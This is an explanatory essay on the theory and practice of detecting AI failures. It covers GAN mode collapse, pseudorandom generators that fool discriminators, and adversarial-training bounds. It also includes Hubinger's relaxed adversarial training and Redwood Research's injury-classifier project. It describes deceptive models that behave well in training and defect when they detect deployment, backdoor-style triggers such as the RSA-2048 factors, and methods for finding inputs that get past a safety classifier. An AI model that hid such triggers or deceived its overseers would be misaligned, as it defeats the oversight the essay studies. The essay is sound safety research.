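ALI did better. It also trains an encoder, a network that turns images back into the generator's input, and its discriminator judges each image together with that input. But *Theoretical limitations of Encoder-Decoder GAN architectures* (2017) proves that this objective doesn't rule out collapse either. A generator can come close to the optimum while producing only a finite number of distinct images, and that number grows more slowly than the square of the discriminator's size. ALI's training may still favour variety in practice.

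Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with eight sizes of discriminator, the largest about 64 times the smallest. The variety of generated faces grew roughly in proportion to the discriminator's size, then levelled off. The initial growth agrees with the theory, in which the size of the support that can fool a discriminator grows almost in proportion to $p$. They called this a crude first test because they changed only the width of the discriminator's layers.

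The birthday test can mislead in several ways. If a generator produces one image 10% of the time and spreads the rest over billions of others, a sample of 20 will probably contain a duplicate, and the test will estimate a support of about 400. Arora and Zhang reply that such uneven output is a fault in a generator. Poor image quality can also distort the test. When they tested a generator of bedroom pictures, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. Among the other images, even the closest pairs did not look alike. And if the program that searches for duplicates misses some, the estimated support will be too high.

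Developers who use a generator to produce failures could apply the same test to it, but a good result would prove little about how many kinds of failure the generator covers, because the test only detects repetition. A language model could write a million differently worded versions of one harmful request without producing a duplicate, and still leave out most kinds of failure.

### Generators that fool much larger discriminators

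The generator in Arora and colleagues' proof is much larger than the discriminator it fools, because it must store every output it can produce. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives strong reasons to think that making the discriminator larger than the generator does not always prevent this failure.

Chen and colleagues start from pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. In a local pseudorandom generator, each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, however long the seed. They assume that local pseudorandom generators exist whose output length is the seed length raised to some power greater than one.

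One candidate, proposed by the cryptographer Oded Goldreich, computes each output bit by applying a fixed rule to the bits at a few randomly chosen positions in the seed. Chen and colleagues tried a version that turns 50 seed bits into 200 output bits, each computed from five seed bits. The rule takes the logical AND of two of the five, then combines the result with the other three using "exclusive or", which returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

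The argument has three parts, which this small version illustrates:

1. **The generator is simple.** Each output bit depends on five inputs, so a small neural network can compute it, and the whole generator needs only a few layers.
2. **Its outputs are far from the target.** The target is the uniform distribution over all $2^{200}$ strings, but 50 seed bits give at most $2^{50}$ outputs. The generator can produce at most about one string in $10^{45}$. Chen and colleagues prove that any distribution on so few strings has a large Wasserstein distance from the target.
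3. **Discriminators cannot notice.** Suppose a discriminator could tell the two distributions apart, and that its size, depth and steepness were polynomial, meaning that they grew no faster than some fixed power of the length of the string. An ordinary logic circuit of polynomial size could then do the same, which would break the pseudorandom generator and contradict the assumption.

The theorem describes what happens as the seed grows, and it applies to many targets besides strings of bits. Chen and colleagues group the output bits into fractions between 0 and 1 and pass them to another network, which turns them into samples from a more realistic target, such as a distribution of images. The target must be "diverse", meaning that no distribution concentrated on $2^m$ points comes close to it, where $m$ is the length of the seed. The generator then passes every polynomial-size discriminator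 of limited steepness, with average scores on generated and target samples differing by less than one divided by any fixed power of the number of dimensions.

In the paper's experiment, four discriminators with one to four hidden layers were trained on the 200-bit strings. All four did worse on test strings than a discriminator that always outputs ½. This result illustrates the theorem but adds little evidence for it, because standard training can fail to find a good discriminator even when one exists.

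The construction shows how a system could pass as acceptable when all its outputs are unacceptable. If a failure is defined as any string this generator can produce, every one of its outputs is a failure, while a truly random string almost never is. Anyone who knows the seed can check a string immediately by running the generator, but a discriminator without the seed can do no better than guess. In another proof, Chen and colleagues use the same property, whether some seed produces a given string, as an example of a function that is hard to compute. This failure is artificial, but a real one could resemble it, such as a hidden flaw that only a program's author knows how to trigger.

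### How far the cryptographic result reaches

The theorem depends on an assumption that Chen and colleagues describe as widely believed. They point out that several large families of algorithms provably cannot break Goldreich's construction. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) still treats the construction as an influential candidate. According to *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025), some algorithms can distinguish the output of local generators from random bits, but they take subexponential time. They are faster than trying every seed but slower than polynomial time, so they don't contradict the assumption.

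Cryptographers have looked to a property called expansion for security. It means roughly that any small group of output bits depends on many different seed bits. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) constructs generators that have good expansion and use a prominent rule called XOR-MAJ, but whose output a polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random bits. The connections between seed bits and output bits in these generators are specially chosen, whereas Goldreich's construction picks them at random. The result therefore doesn't refute the assumption that Goldreich's construction is secure, but it shows that good expansion alone is not enough reason to believe it.

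Chen and colleagues give two reasons not to put too much weight on their own theorem. One is that it concerns a deliberately constructed generator, which they think ordinary GAN training is "quite unlikely" to find. Training may favour simpler generators that a discriminator can catch. This is a good reason not to expect pseudorandom failures to arise by accident, but it is less reassuring when an adversary designs outputs to be undetectable.

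The other objection is that the difference may not matter. If no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the generated outputs from the real ones, the generated ones should be just as good for any practical use, since practical uses also run in polynomial time. This seems right for pictures that people only look at, but it assumes that nobody who uses the outputs knows the seed. Whoever wrote the program with the hidden flaw knows how to trigger it, and the program is harmful for that reason.

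### The trade-off between discrimination and generalisation

Even where a larger discriminator would detect more, it may also memorise its sample. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* that the set of discriminators must be large enough to tell different distributions apart but small enough to avoid this memorisation.

Arora and colleagues give an extreme example of memorising. They draw a sample from a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, whose points mostly lie at a distance of about 1 from the centre. Unless the sample is exponentially large, its Wasserstein distance from that distribution is at least 1.1, because nearly every new point lies far from every sampled point. A discriminator with unlimited capacity would therefore reject even a perfect generator. The equivalent in failure detection is a classifier that has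 memorised its acceptable examples and raises a false alarm at every new one.

Zhang and colleagues prove that even discriminators with a single neuron can, in principle, tell any two different distributions apart. If every possible neuron had the same average output on both distributions, so would every weighted sum of neurons. These sums can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, so the two distributions would have to be the same.

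This result doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, because it only shows that the neural net distance between different distributions is above zero, and that distance can be extremely small. For single ReLU neurons and data in $d$ dimensions, Zhang and colleagues show that a neural net distance of $t$ guarantees a true difference, measured with a close relative of the Wasserstein distance, of at most about $t^{2/(d+3)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 in two dimensions, $t$ must be below about 0.003. For digit images with 784 pixels, it must be below about $10^{-393}$, which no training run could measure.

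The benefit of a small set of discriminators is that its results carry over to new data. Zhang and colleagues prove that the generator's excess error, measured in the neural net distance, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ with $m$ training examples, however large the generator is. They conclude that neural networks of moderate size strike a good balance. That conclusion is reasonable if the goal is realistic images, but it is much less useful for finding out whether rare kinds are missing, because the guarantee is strong only in the neural net distance, which can overlook them.

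### Discriminators built for a known type of generator

Both difficulties arise because the discriminator must handle every possible generator. Bai, Ma and Risteski (2018), in *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, restrict the generator to a known class and design discriminators for that class alone. They call a set of discriminators suitable if, for every generator in the class, a small neural net distance from the target implies a small Wasserstein distance. A generator that achieves a small neural net distance under such a set cannot have dropped many of the target's modes. Because the set is of moderate size, results from samples also carry over to the full distributions.

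They prove that suitable discriminators exist for several classes:

- For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, single ReLU neurons are enough. If the distributions are equally wide in every direction, the neural net distance is smaller than the Wasserstein distance by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. For 784 dimensions that factor is 28, which is a mild loss next to the $10^{-393}$ for arbitrary distributions.
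- For invertible neural networks, whose input one can recover from their output, a special network with one more layer than the generator is enough. Such generators can have exponentially many modes, and most of them must appear in the output of any generator that wins.
- For injective networks, which never send two inputs to the same output, a similar guarantee holds even when the outputs fill only a thin surface in a larger space, as natural images may do.

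The earlier counterexamples don't contradict these guarantees, because the restrictions exclude them. A generator that repeats a stored list of examples is not a Gaussian or an invertible network. Chen and colleagues' generator isn't invertible either, since it first turns its random input into bits, and many inputs give the same bits. Chen and colleagues object that results of this type need strong assumptions about the generator or scale poorly with the number of dimensions.

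Bai and colleagues also assume that the target distribution belongs to the same class as the generators, but they give a reason to doubt this for real images. Under their theory, if an invertible network could produce the data, successful GAN training would bring the generator close to the data in KL divergence, a strict measure of difference. In earlier experiments with invertible generators on real images, GAN training made this divergence much worse. They infer that no invertible network can produce such data, which leaves open the possibility that an injective one might.

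Bai and colleagues conjecture that poor optimisation, rather than a lack of data or capacity, causes much of the collapse seen in practice. People often report that a separate, well-trained discriminator can tell a trained GAN's images from real ones. If so, the discriminator used during training was not the best one of its size, and the generator would not have fooled the best one. Their experiments support the conjecture only on synthetic data. Arora and Zhang found that larger discriminators led to more variety, but this doesn't rule out poor optimisation, since a larger network may also be easier to train well.

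The assumption about the class is hard to meet in failure detection, because developers would need to know that their generator's architecture can produce the full range of failures, including those nobody has found yet. Even then, the guarantee only covers most modes. A generator can satisfy it and still leave out the rarest kinds of failure, because omitting a kind that makes up a share $\delta$ of all failures changes the Wasserstein distance by at most $\delta$ times the width of the space.

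## Is there a limit in principle on detecting every failure?

A larger discriminator can memorise more, but it still has to judge failures unlike anything in its training data. Theorists have asked whether any detector, however large, could handle those. Their positive answers all depend on something extra, such as labelled errors, an attacker that never misses, or permission to refuse to answer.

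### Unrelated kinds of failure

Suppose outputs come in 1,000 kinds, each either harmful or harmless, and a detector has trained on labelled examples of 600 of them. There are $2^{400}$ ways to label the other 400, or about $10^{120}$, and all of them fit the training data. If the kinds are unrelated, the known labels give no reason to prefer one of these labellings to another. Averaged over all of them, any detector judges 200 of the 400 kinds correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin. For any detector, there is also one labelling under which it gets all 400 wrong. Flagging every unfamiliar kind as harmful would avoid missed failures among them, but it would also raise a false alarm for every harmless kind.

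An assumption that rules out most of the labellings would help, but more examples of the same 600 kinds or a bigger network would not. Suppose someone can rank the kinds by severity, and the harmful kinds are exactly those above some cutoff. Only 1,001 labellings are then possible, and a developer can find the cutoff with 10 labels by repeatedly labelling the middle kind in the remaining range.

Learning theorists measure this freedom with the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the permitted rules can label in every possible way. It is 1,000 for the unrelated kinds and 1 for the cutoff. Neural networks also rely on an unstated assumption, since they tend to give similar scores to inputs that they represent similarly. Developers can check how well this works only on the kinds of failure they have found.

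### Learning from correct examples alone

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that must decide whether a language model can ever produce a false statement. It judges the model as a whole, not individual statements. The detector has an infinite list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements true in it, and one of them is the real world. An adversary shows it true statements one at a time, in any order that eventually includes them all. The detector can also check whether a statement is true in a given world and whether the model can produce it. After each statement from the adversary, it outputs a guess about whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point onwards.

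Karbasi and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when a learner could work out from the same statements which world is real. Theorists have studied that problem since the 1960s under the name of language identification, and it is impossible for most collections of worlds. The proof turns a solution to either problem into a solution to the other:

- **From identification to detection.** Take the identifier's current guess about the real world. Go through a growing list of statements, looking for one that the model can produce and that is false in the guessed world. Once the guess is right, the search eventually finds any hallucination.
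- **From detection to identification.** Discard every world that lacks a true statement already seen. This leaves the real world and worlds that contain all its truths plus some falsehoods. Treat each remaining world as if it were a language model and run the detector on it. The detector eventually rejects the worlds that are too large, so the learner picks the first one on the list that passes.

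Their example of an impossible case is mistaken. Each world in it consists of the multiples of some number, and the greatest common divisor of the examples soon reveals that number. In a standard example that does work, statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true or only the first $n$ are, for some unknown $n$, and the model can produce every one. The adversary shows statements in order until the detector guesses that the model is fine, which it must do at some point because all the statements might be true. The adversary then repeats the latest statement until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates, which it must do because the true statements might end there. Then the adversary resumes the list, and the cycle repeats. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true, yet the detector keeps switching between the two guesses forever.

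Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled errors remove the obstacle. If the adversary must show the detector every possible statement, marked true or false, detection always succeeds eventually. The detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements marked false, and flags the model as hallucinating once it finds one. This result gives only weak support for training on known failures, as Tian and colleagues did with collected anomalies, because the detector only looks up errors it has been shown and never generalises. If the first error that the model can produce is the billionth statement in the sequence, the detector wrongly approves the model until it reaches that statement. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a practical detector would need, and whether the result survives mistakes in the labels.

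### How many successful attacks a learner needs

In adversarial training, an attacker chooses the errors, which can be much more efficient than waiting for them to turn up. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) worked out how many attacks are enough. Each ordinary example has a set of altered versions, such as disguised versions of a banned message, but the learner doesn't know which alterations are possible. The learner can consult a "perfect attack oracle", which takes a classifier and an example and either returns an altered version that the classifier gets wrong or certifies that none exists.

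Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, is a red-team loop that takes one training example at a time and updates the classifier after every successful attack. It stops after a full pass through the examples with no successful attack.

The number of successful attacks depends on the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by showing it examples one at a time, provided that some permitted rule fits them all. Every successful attack is one such mistake. If the Littlestone dimension is $L$, CycleRobust with the best learner suffers at most $L$ successful attacks. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final classifier has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ under the worst possible alterations, provided that it trains on about

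$$m \approx \frac{L + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples, ignoring a constant. The total number of calls to the oracle is about $mL$, since each successful attack can require another pass through the examples.

For a cutoff at one of a million values, $L$ is about 20, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake. For 1,000 unrelated kinds of failure, $L$ is 1,000, so the attacker may have to demonstrate each kind separately. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so by the same halving argument $L$ is at most 16 million, though taking a vote among all those networks would be impractical. Montasser and colleagues note that nobody has a comparable guarantee for ordinary adversarial training.

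They also prove that some dependence on $L$ is unavoidable. For cutoffs, the number of calls must grow in proportion to $L$, even if the learner knows the exact distribution of ordinary examples. If the cutoff can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, $L$ is infinite and no finite number of calls is enough, although the VC dimension is 1.

The perfect oracle is the least realistic part of this result, since no red team can certify that it has found every attack. Montasser and colleagues give a weaker guarantee for an imperfect attacker. The learner keeps updating until one version of the classifier survives enough consecutive attacks, and that version will probably resist future attacks as long as the attacker doesn't change. A stronger attacker may still beat it easily. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*,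 report that adversarial training struggles in practice with failures unlike the attacks used in training.

One guarantee holds against every attacker, including one that adapts. If the operators discover each successful attack and update the classifier after it, at most $L$ attacks will succeed. An e-mail provider could tolerate 20 successful spam campaigns, but the guarantee is of little use if a single success would be a catastrophe, or if the operators never learn that an attack succeeded. It also assumes that some permitted rule handles every alteration correctly.

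### Is detecting an attack easier than classifying it?

Rejecting a suspicious input seems easier than labelling it correctly, so many researchers have tried letting classifiers reject adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to cause an error. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time doesn't matter, the option to reject lets a classifier withstand changes at most twice as large as it could without it.

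Suppose a detector labels a normal input $x$ correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that always answers and is correct for every change of up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given an altered input $\hat{x}$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches within distance $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an input that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that input. Such an input exists because the detector accepts $x$, which is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. Any other input it finds is at most $\varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$ from $x$, so the detector labels it correctly too. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half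 as many.

Conversely, a classifier that resists changes of up to $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for changes of up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any point within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If the detector accepts an altered input within $\varepsilon$ of the original, the point halfway between them has the same label as the original, because the classifier is robust, and the same label as the altered input, because the detector accepted it. The altered input is therefore labelled correctly.

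Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector for CIFAR-10 photographs was claimed to be 75% accurate against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier that is 75% accurate against changes of size 1.45, but the best known classifier was only 30% accurate against them. Tramèr attributes such claims mainly to weak testing, since most of the researchers had tried only fixed attacks, not ones designed for their detector. Stronger attacks later defeated many of the detectors completely.

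The implied classifiers are too slow to be practical because they require a search within $\varepsilon/2$, which is intractable for a neural network. A detector could therefore be practical even where the equivalent classifier is not. Tramèr is still suspicious because robustness seems to be limited more by the amount of data than by computing power, and the conversion needs no extra data. The proof also requires a distance measure under which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their individual sizes. There is no obvious measure of this kind for some image attacks, such as pasting on a patch, or for most ways of rewording a harmful request. The theorem therefore gives no direct estimate of how hard it is to detect harmful text.

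### Guarantees that depend on refusing to answer

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped the restriction to small changes and let the adversary submit any inputs at all. A classifier that must always answer has no defence here, since an adversary can keep repeating a single error. Goldwasser and colleagues let the classifier abstain, and they let it see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

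1. Train an ordinary classifier $h$ on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.

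The proof assumes that the correct rule is a classifier of this type. That rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs it still answers, the correct rule would be suitable for step 2, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new examples from the same source.

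With $n$ training examples, $n$ test inputs and VC dimension $d$, let

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier answers wrongly on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of future inputs from the test source and rejects at most $\varepsilon^*$ of ordinary ones. For $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and ten million examples of each sort, these limits are 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the square-root dependence on the number of examples is unavoidable in the worst case. Cutting the guaranteed error rate by a factor of ten therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples, and reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 100 trillion of each sort.

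This guarantee limits how often errors get through. If a spammer sends the same misclassified image thousands of times, Rejectron finds a large group of inputs on which classifiers disagree and rejects them all. But an adversary who needs to succeed only once can hide a single harmful input among the permitted errors. At the rate above, the guarantee allows up to 230,000 errors in ten million inputs.

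Rejectron also has no fixed limit on how many test inputs it rejects. The number depends on how far they differ from the training examples, and if the two have nothing in common, it may reject everything. This is acceptable when the unfamiliar inputs are attacks, but Rejectron would also reject new kinds of requests from harmless users. Operators also need the test inputs in advance, or must be willing to reject some in hindsight. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), which extends this work, notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the unlabelled test inputs are necessary.

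### Failures that no adversary can produce

Even unlimited data may not help if recognising a harmful input takes too much computation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models have no efficient external filter for harmful prompts, and that in some settings no efficient filter can catch harmful outputs either. A different problem arises when a failure would be easy to recognise but nobody can produce it during training.

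*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes, and nobody has published the primes. Suppose that a model behaves well unless its input contains them. The model can check for them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour. Adversarial training would therefore not produce a failing example. If someone published the primes after the model's release, they could appear in its input and cause it to misbehave.

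Any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy could trigger a failure in this way. Redwood Research, the organisation behind Ziegler and colleagues' injury classifier, gives the example of a model that fails when it sees a valid Bitcoin blockchain long enough to suggest that the year is 2030. The blockchain is a public record that takes an enormous amount of computation to extend, so an adversary can't forge the blocks for the missing years. With RSA-2048, the adversary at least knows that a triggering input exists, because the number is known not to be prime. Hubinger points out that a model could instead fail only on an input that may not exist, and then it might not be feasible even to prove that the danger is real.

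These triggers are contrived, and a model would be unlikely to acquire one by accident. Hubinger is concerned about a deceptive model, which behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other aim after release. Such a model would have a reason to look for any reliable sign that training was over, which could be as simple as a date later than any in its training data. An adversary can easily write a false date, but the model might also be able to tell that the rest of the input did not match it.

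### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Christiano's proposed solution, relaxed adversarial training, makes the adversary's job easier by letting it describe a class of inputs instead of producing a specific input that makes the model fail. The description is called a pseudo-input, and an example is "any text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be bad.

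The target is "unacceptable" behaviour, which is narrower than poor performance. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both count as acceptable. Christiano wants a standard that a model can always meet without the task becoming much harder. The descriptions of inputs need limits for the same reason. "An input that contains X" is allowed, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could be safe on inputs defined by its own failure.

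Hubinger would replace this restriction with probabilities. If $\alpha$ is a description and "bad" means unacceptable behaviour, the estimated risk is

$$P(\text{bad}) \approx \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\, P(\text{bad} \mid \alpha)$$

If the overseer thinks there is a 5% chance that the factors will appear in the model's inputs after release, and an 80% chance that the model would then misbehave, training penalises the model based on the combined probability of 4%. An absurd description does little harm because its probability is close to zero.

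The product for any single description can't exceed the true risk, but it can be much lower. If a model has ten unrelated triggers, each with a 1% chance of causing a failure, an adversary who describes one of them reveals a risk of 1% when the total is nearly 10%. A description that covered all ten would give the right figure, but the adversary would have to know about them all. Unrelated kinds of failure therefore remain a problem, although describing a kind may be much easier than producing an example of it.

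Most of the difficulty moves to the overseer, which can't run the model on an input that nobody can write. It has to predict the model's behaviour from the model's internal workings. Hubinger sets four conditions for this to work:

1. When the overseer is confident that the risk is low, the risk really is low.
2. For every model that is too risky, some description would convince the overseer of this.
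3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. Training can find a model that the overseer is able to confirm as safe.

An overseer that distrusts everything it doesn't understand would largely meet the second and third conditions, since the adversary would only have to suggest a plausible failure that the overseer couldn't rule out. But it would also reject safe models it didn't understand. Hubinger therefore considers the fourth condition the most critical, because it requires a capable, safe model that is transparent enough for someone to verify its safety. Developers might achieve this by using tools to inspect a trained model, rewarding transparency during training, or choosing a more transparent design. Hubinger thinks they will probably need a combination, and that the proposal has little chance of working without such methods.

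The proposal also needs an overseer that understands the model better than the model understands itself. Hubinger plans to build the overseer from the model, which people would consult and use to help with the inspection. A deceptive model could then mislead its own overseer. One possible safeguard is to use an earlier version that the developers already trust, and to check each new version before training has had time to make it deceptive. If a check finds a problem, the developers can search the saved versions for where it began and retrain from just before that point. This works only if the checks are frequent enough, and nobody can calculate the required frequency without knowing how quickly a model could learn to deceive its overseer.

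Casper and colleagues use a more limited form of relaxation, called latent adversarial training. Their adversary changes the network's activations directly, so it doesn't need to find an input that would produce them. In principle, it could reproduce the activations that the factors of RSA-2048 would cause, without factoring the number. But it would still have to find those activations among a vast number of others, many of which no real input would cause.

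## What happened when researchers tried to train a classifier to miss nothing?

Ordinary adversarial training needs actual examples of failures, not just descriptions of them. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, seriously tested this method in 2021 and 2022 with the injury classifier mentioned earlier. The team hoped to train the classifier until nobody could find an injury it missed. Surge AI, which supplied many of the project's labellers, described the target as 99.999% reliability. The models are long out of date, but the team published detailed measurements and later a frank account of what went wrong.

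### The task

The system read three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which nobody was hurt. A language model proposed sentences until one passed the classifier, which blocked any it flagged as possibly describing an injury. Injuries stood in for the catastrophes that a more powerful AI system might cause.

Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, splits the problem of making advanced AI safe into two parts. The first is that people may be unable to judge whether a system's actions are good. The second is that, even when they can, the system may still do something disastrous in a rare situation. The project set aside the first part by choosing a failure that any careful reader could recognise. No program could recognise it reliably, though, so every label took human time. Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, told Filan in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability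 with Daniel Ziegler* that he wanted such a task because it was more realistic, and because researchers with an automatic checker might be tempted to run it far more often than they could in practice.

The rules counted a sentence as injurious if its most natural reading introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death also counted, as did a sentence that made an earlier injury seem worse. Damage to robots and skeletons did not count, and the labellers had to ask whether injuries to vampires did.

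The generator was GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model that the team trained further on fan fiction. They mistakenly used only the first part of an alphabetical archive, so stories about the teenage spy Alex Rider dominated the training data. Ziegler acknowledged to Filan that tests on this generator's outputs might therefore cover only a particular range of injuries.

The classifier was a 304-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, a language model for analysing text. The team first trained it on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt and its continuation. Injuries are rare in random excerpts, so the team searched for likely examples with rules such as looking for "sliced" near a weapon but not near food. This raised the share of injuries to 10%. When labellers were unsure about a snippet, the team counted it as injurious for training.

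### Three sources of adversarial examples

Ziegler and colleagues then attacked the classifier in three rounds, retraining it after each:

1. People wrote snippets from scratch on a website that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought it injurious and the score was below 0.05. This gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a larger language model, paraphrased the snippets that people had written. The team kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and people labelled them. This gave 12,514 examples.
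3. People rewrote existing injurious snippets with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and offered replacements, sorted by how far each would lower it. This gave 4,904 examples.

Only some of the examples were real failures. Labellers marked 46% of the first set, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites as injurious, so the three rounds produced about 6,400 examples with clear injuries.

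The team also tried to train a language model as the attacker. They had no automatic way to recognise a real injury, so they rewarded it for snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Often the classifiers disagreed because one had wrongly blocked a harmless snippet. The attacker also suffered from mode collapse.

They had doubted this approach anyway, because if a language model had learned enough to reliably write injuries that the classifier missed, the classifier should have been able to learn the same thing from the same training data. Filan objected that an automated attacker could still add information by showing human labellers snippets they would not otherwise have seen. Ziegler agreed that it could be useful for exploration.

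### A strict threshold at little cost

The team set the threshold by asking people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations, counting a tie as half a win for each. They chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that people would prefer the filtered continuation at least 48% of the time. That threshold was about 0.002 for every classifier.

At that level, the classifiers blocked about a quarter of random snippets but 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed during use. The second figure is higher because a violent prompt may need many attempts before one passes, and each attempt counts toward the rate. In a final check on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the sentences filtered by the last classifier to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, so filtering had almost no effect on quality.

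This is easy with stories because almost any scene can continue in many acceptable ways. Filan contrasted this with winning at Go, where few moves work. Ziegler agreed, and expected that a strict threshold would hurt performance much more on a task with less freedom. The comparison also covered only the next sentence. Ziegler thought that a whole story written under the filter would probably become "kind of boring".

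### Estimating a failure rate of a few in 100,000

To measure failures in ordinary use, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without searching for injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. They found injuries in 2,447 snippets, or 2.4%.

The team needed to know how often an injury would remain after filtering. Counting the injuries among the snippets that the classifier accepts can give far too low a figure. Suppose half of all prompts are calm scenes and half are fights. The classifier accepts every continuation of a calm scene, and none of them contains an injury. It accepts only 50 in every 1,000 continuations of a fight, and one of those 50 contains an injury. Given 1,000 continuations of each type, it accepts 1,050, of which one contains an injury, so the failure rate appears to be about 0.1%.

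In use, however, the generator keeps producing sentences until the classifier accepts one. Every fight prompt then ends with an accepted sentence, and one in 50 of those sentences is injurious. Since half of all prompts are fights, the true failure rate is 1%.

Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to prompts on which the classifier rejects a lot. If it accepts a share $a_i$ of the continuations of prompt $i$, the accepted snippet from that prompt gets weight $w_i = 1/a_i$. With $c_i = 1$ for an injury and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

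$$\hat{F} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where both sums run over the accepted snippets. In the example, each accepted fight snippet has weight 20, so the estimate is 20/(1,000 + 20 × 50), or 1%.

The weights need no human labels. For each accepted snippet, the generator wrote 100 more continuations of the same prompt, and the classifier scored them. The team could also reuse one labelled set for all four classifiers. Ziegler told Filan that labelling each classifier's filtered outputs separately would have taken four times as many labels.

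| Training data | Misses among 2,447 injuries | Estimated failure rate after filtering | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial snippets | 2 | 0.0030% | 0–0.0070% |
| Adding unaided attacks | 3 | 0.0049% | 0–0.0100% |
| Adding paraphrases | 2 | 0.0034% | 0–0.0080% |
| Adding tool-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0.0022% | 0–0.0056% |

Before any adversarial training, filtering with the first classifier reduced injuries from 2.4% of outputs to about 0.003%. Its coverage by frequency was already 99.92%. Adversarial training made no measurable difference, but a test of this size could hardly have detected one. Halving the miss rate would have reduced the expected number of misses from two to one, a change that could easily happen by chance.

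The intervals are probably too narrow as well. The weights add up to roughly the number of prompts, so the first classifier's two misses had a combined weight of about 3 out of 100,000. One more miss on a prompt where the classifier accepted only 1 in 100 continuations would have raised its estimated failure rate to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the sample probably lacked a few such misses.

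The four classifiers together missed only four distinct snippets. The researchers judged one of these to be clearly injurious. It mentioned in passing that a character had died, and the last classifier caught it. The two snippets that the last classifier missed were more debatable. One said that a man "didn't look so good" when last seen, and the other mentioned a past life, which implied an earlier death.

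### How long it took to find a failure

The team also measured how long contractors needed to find an injurious snippet that the classifier would accept at its working threshold. In the main test, contractors used the tool for 14 days and switched at random between classifiers, without knowing which one they were attacking. Other people checked that the snippets were injurious. A smaller experiment compared contractors with and without the tool.

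| Minutes per failure found (95% interval) | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

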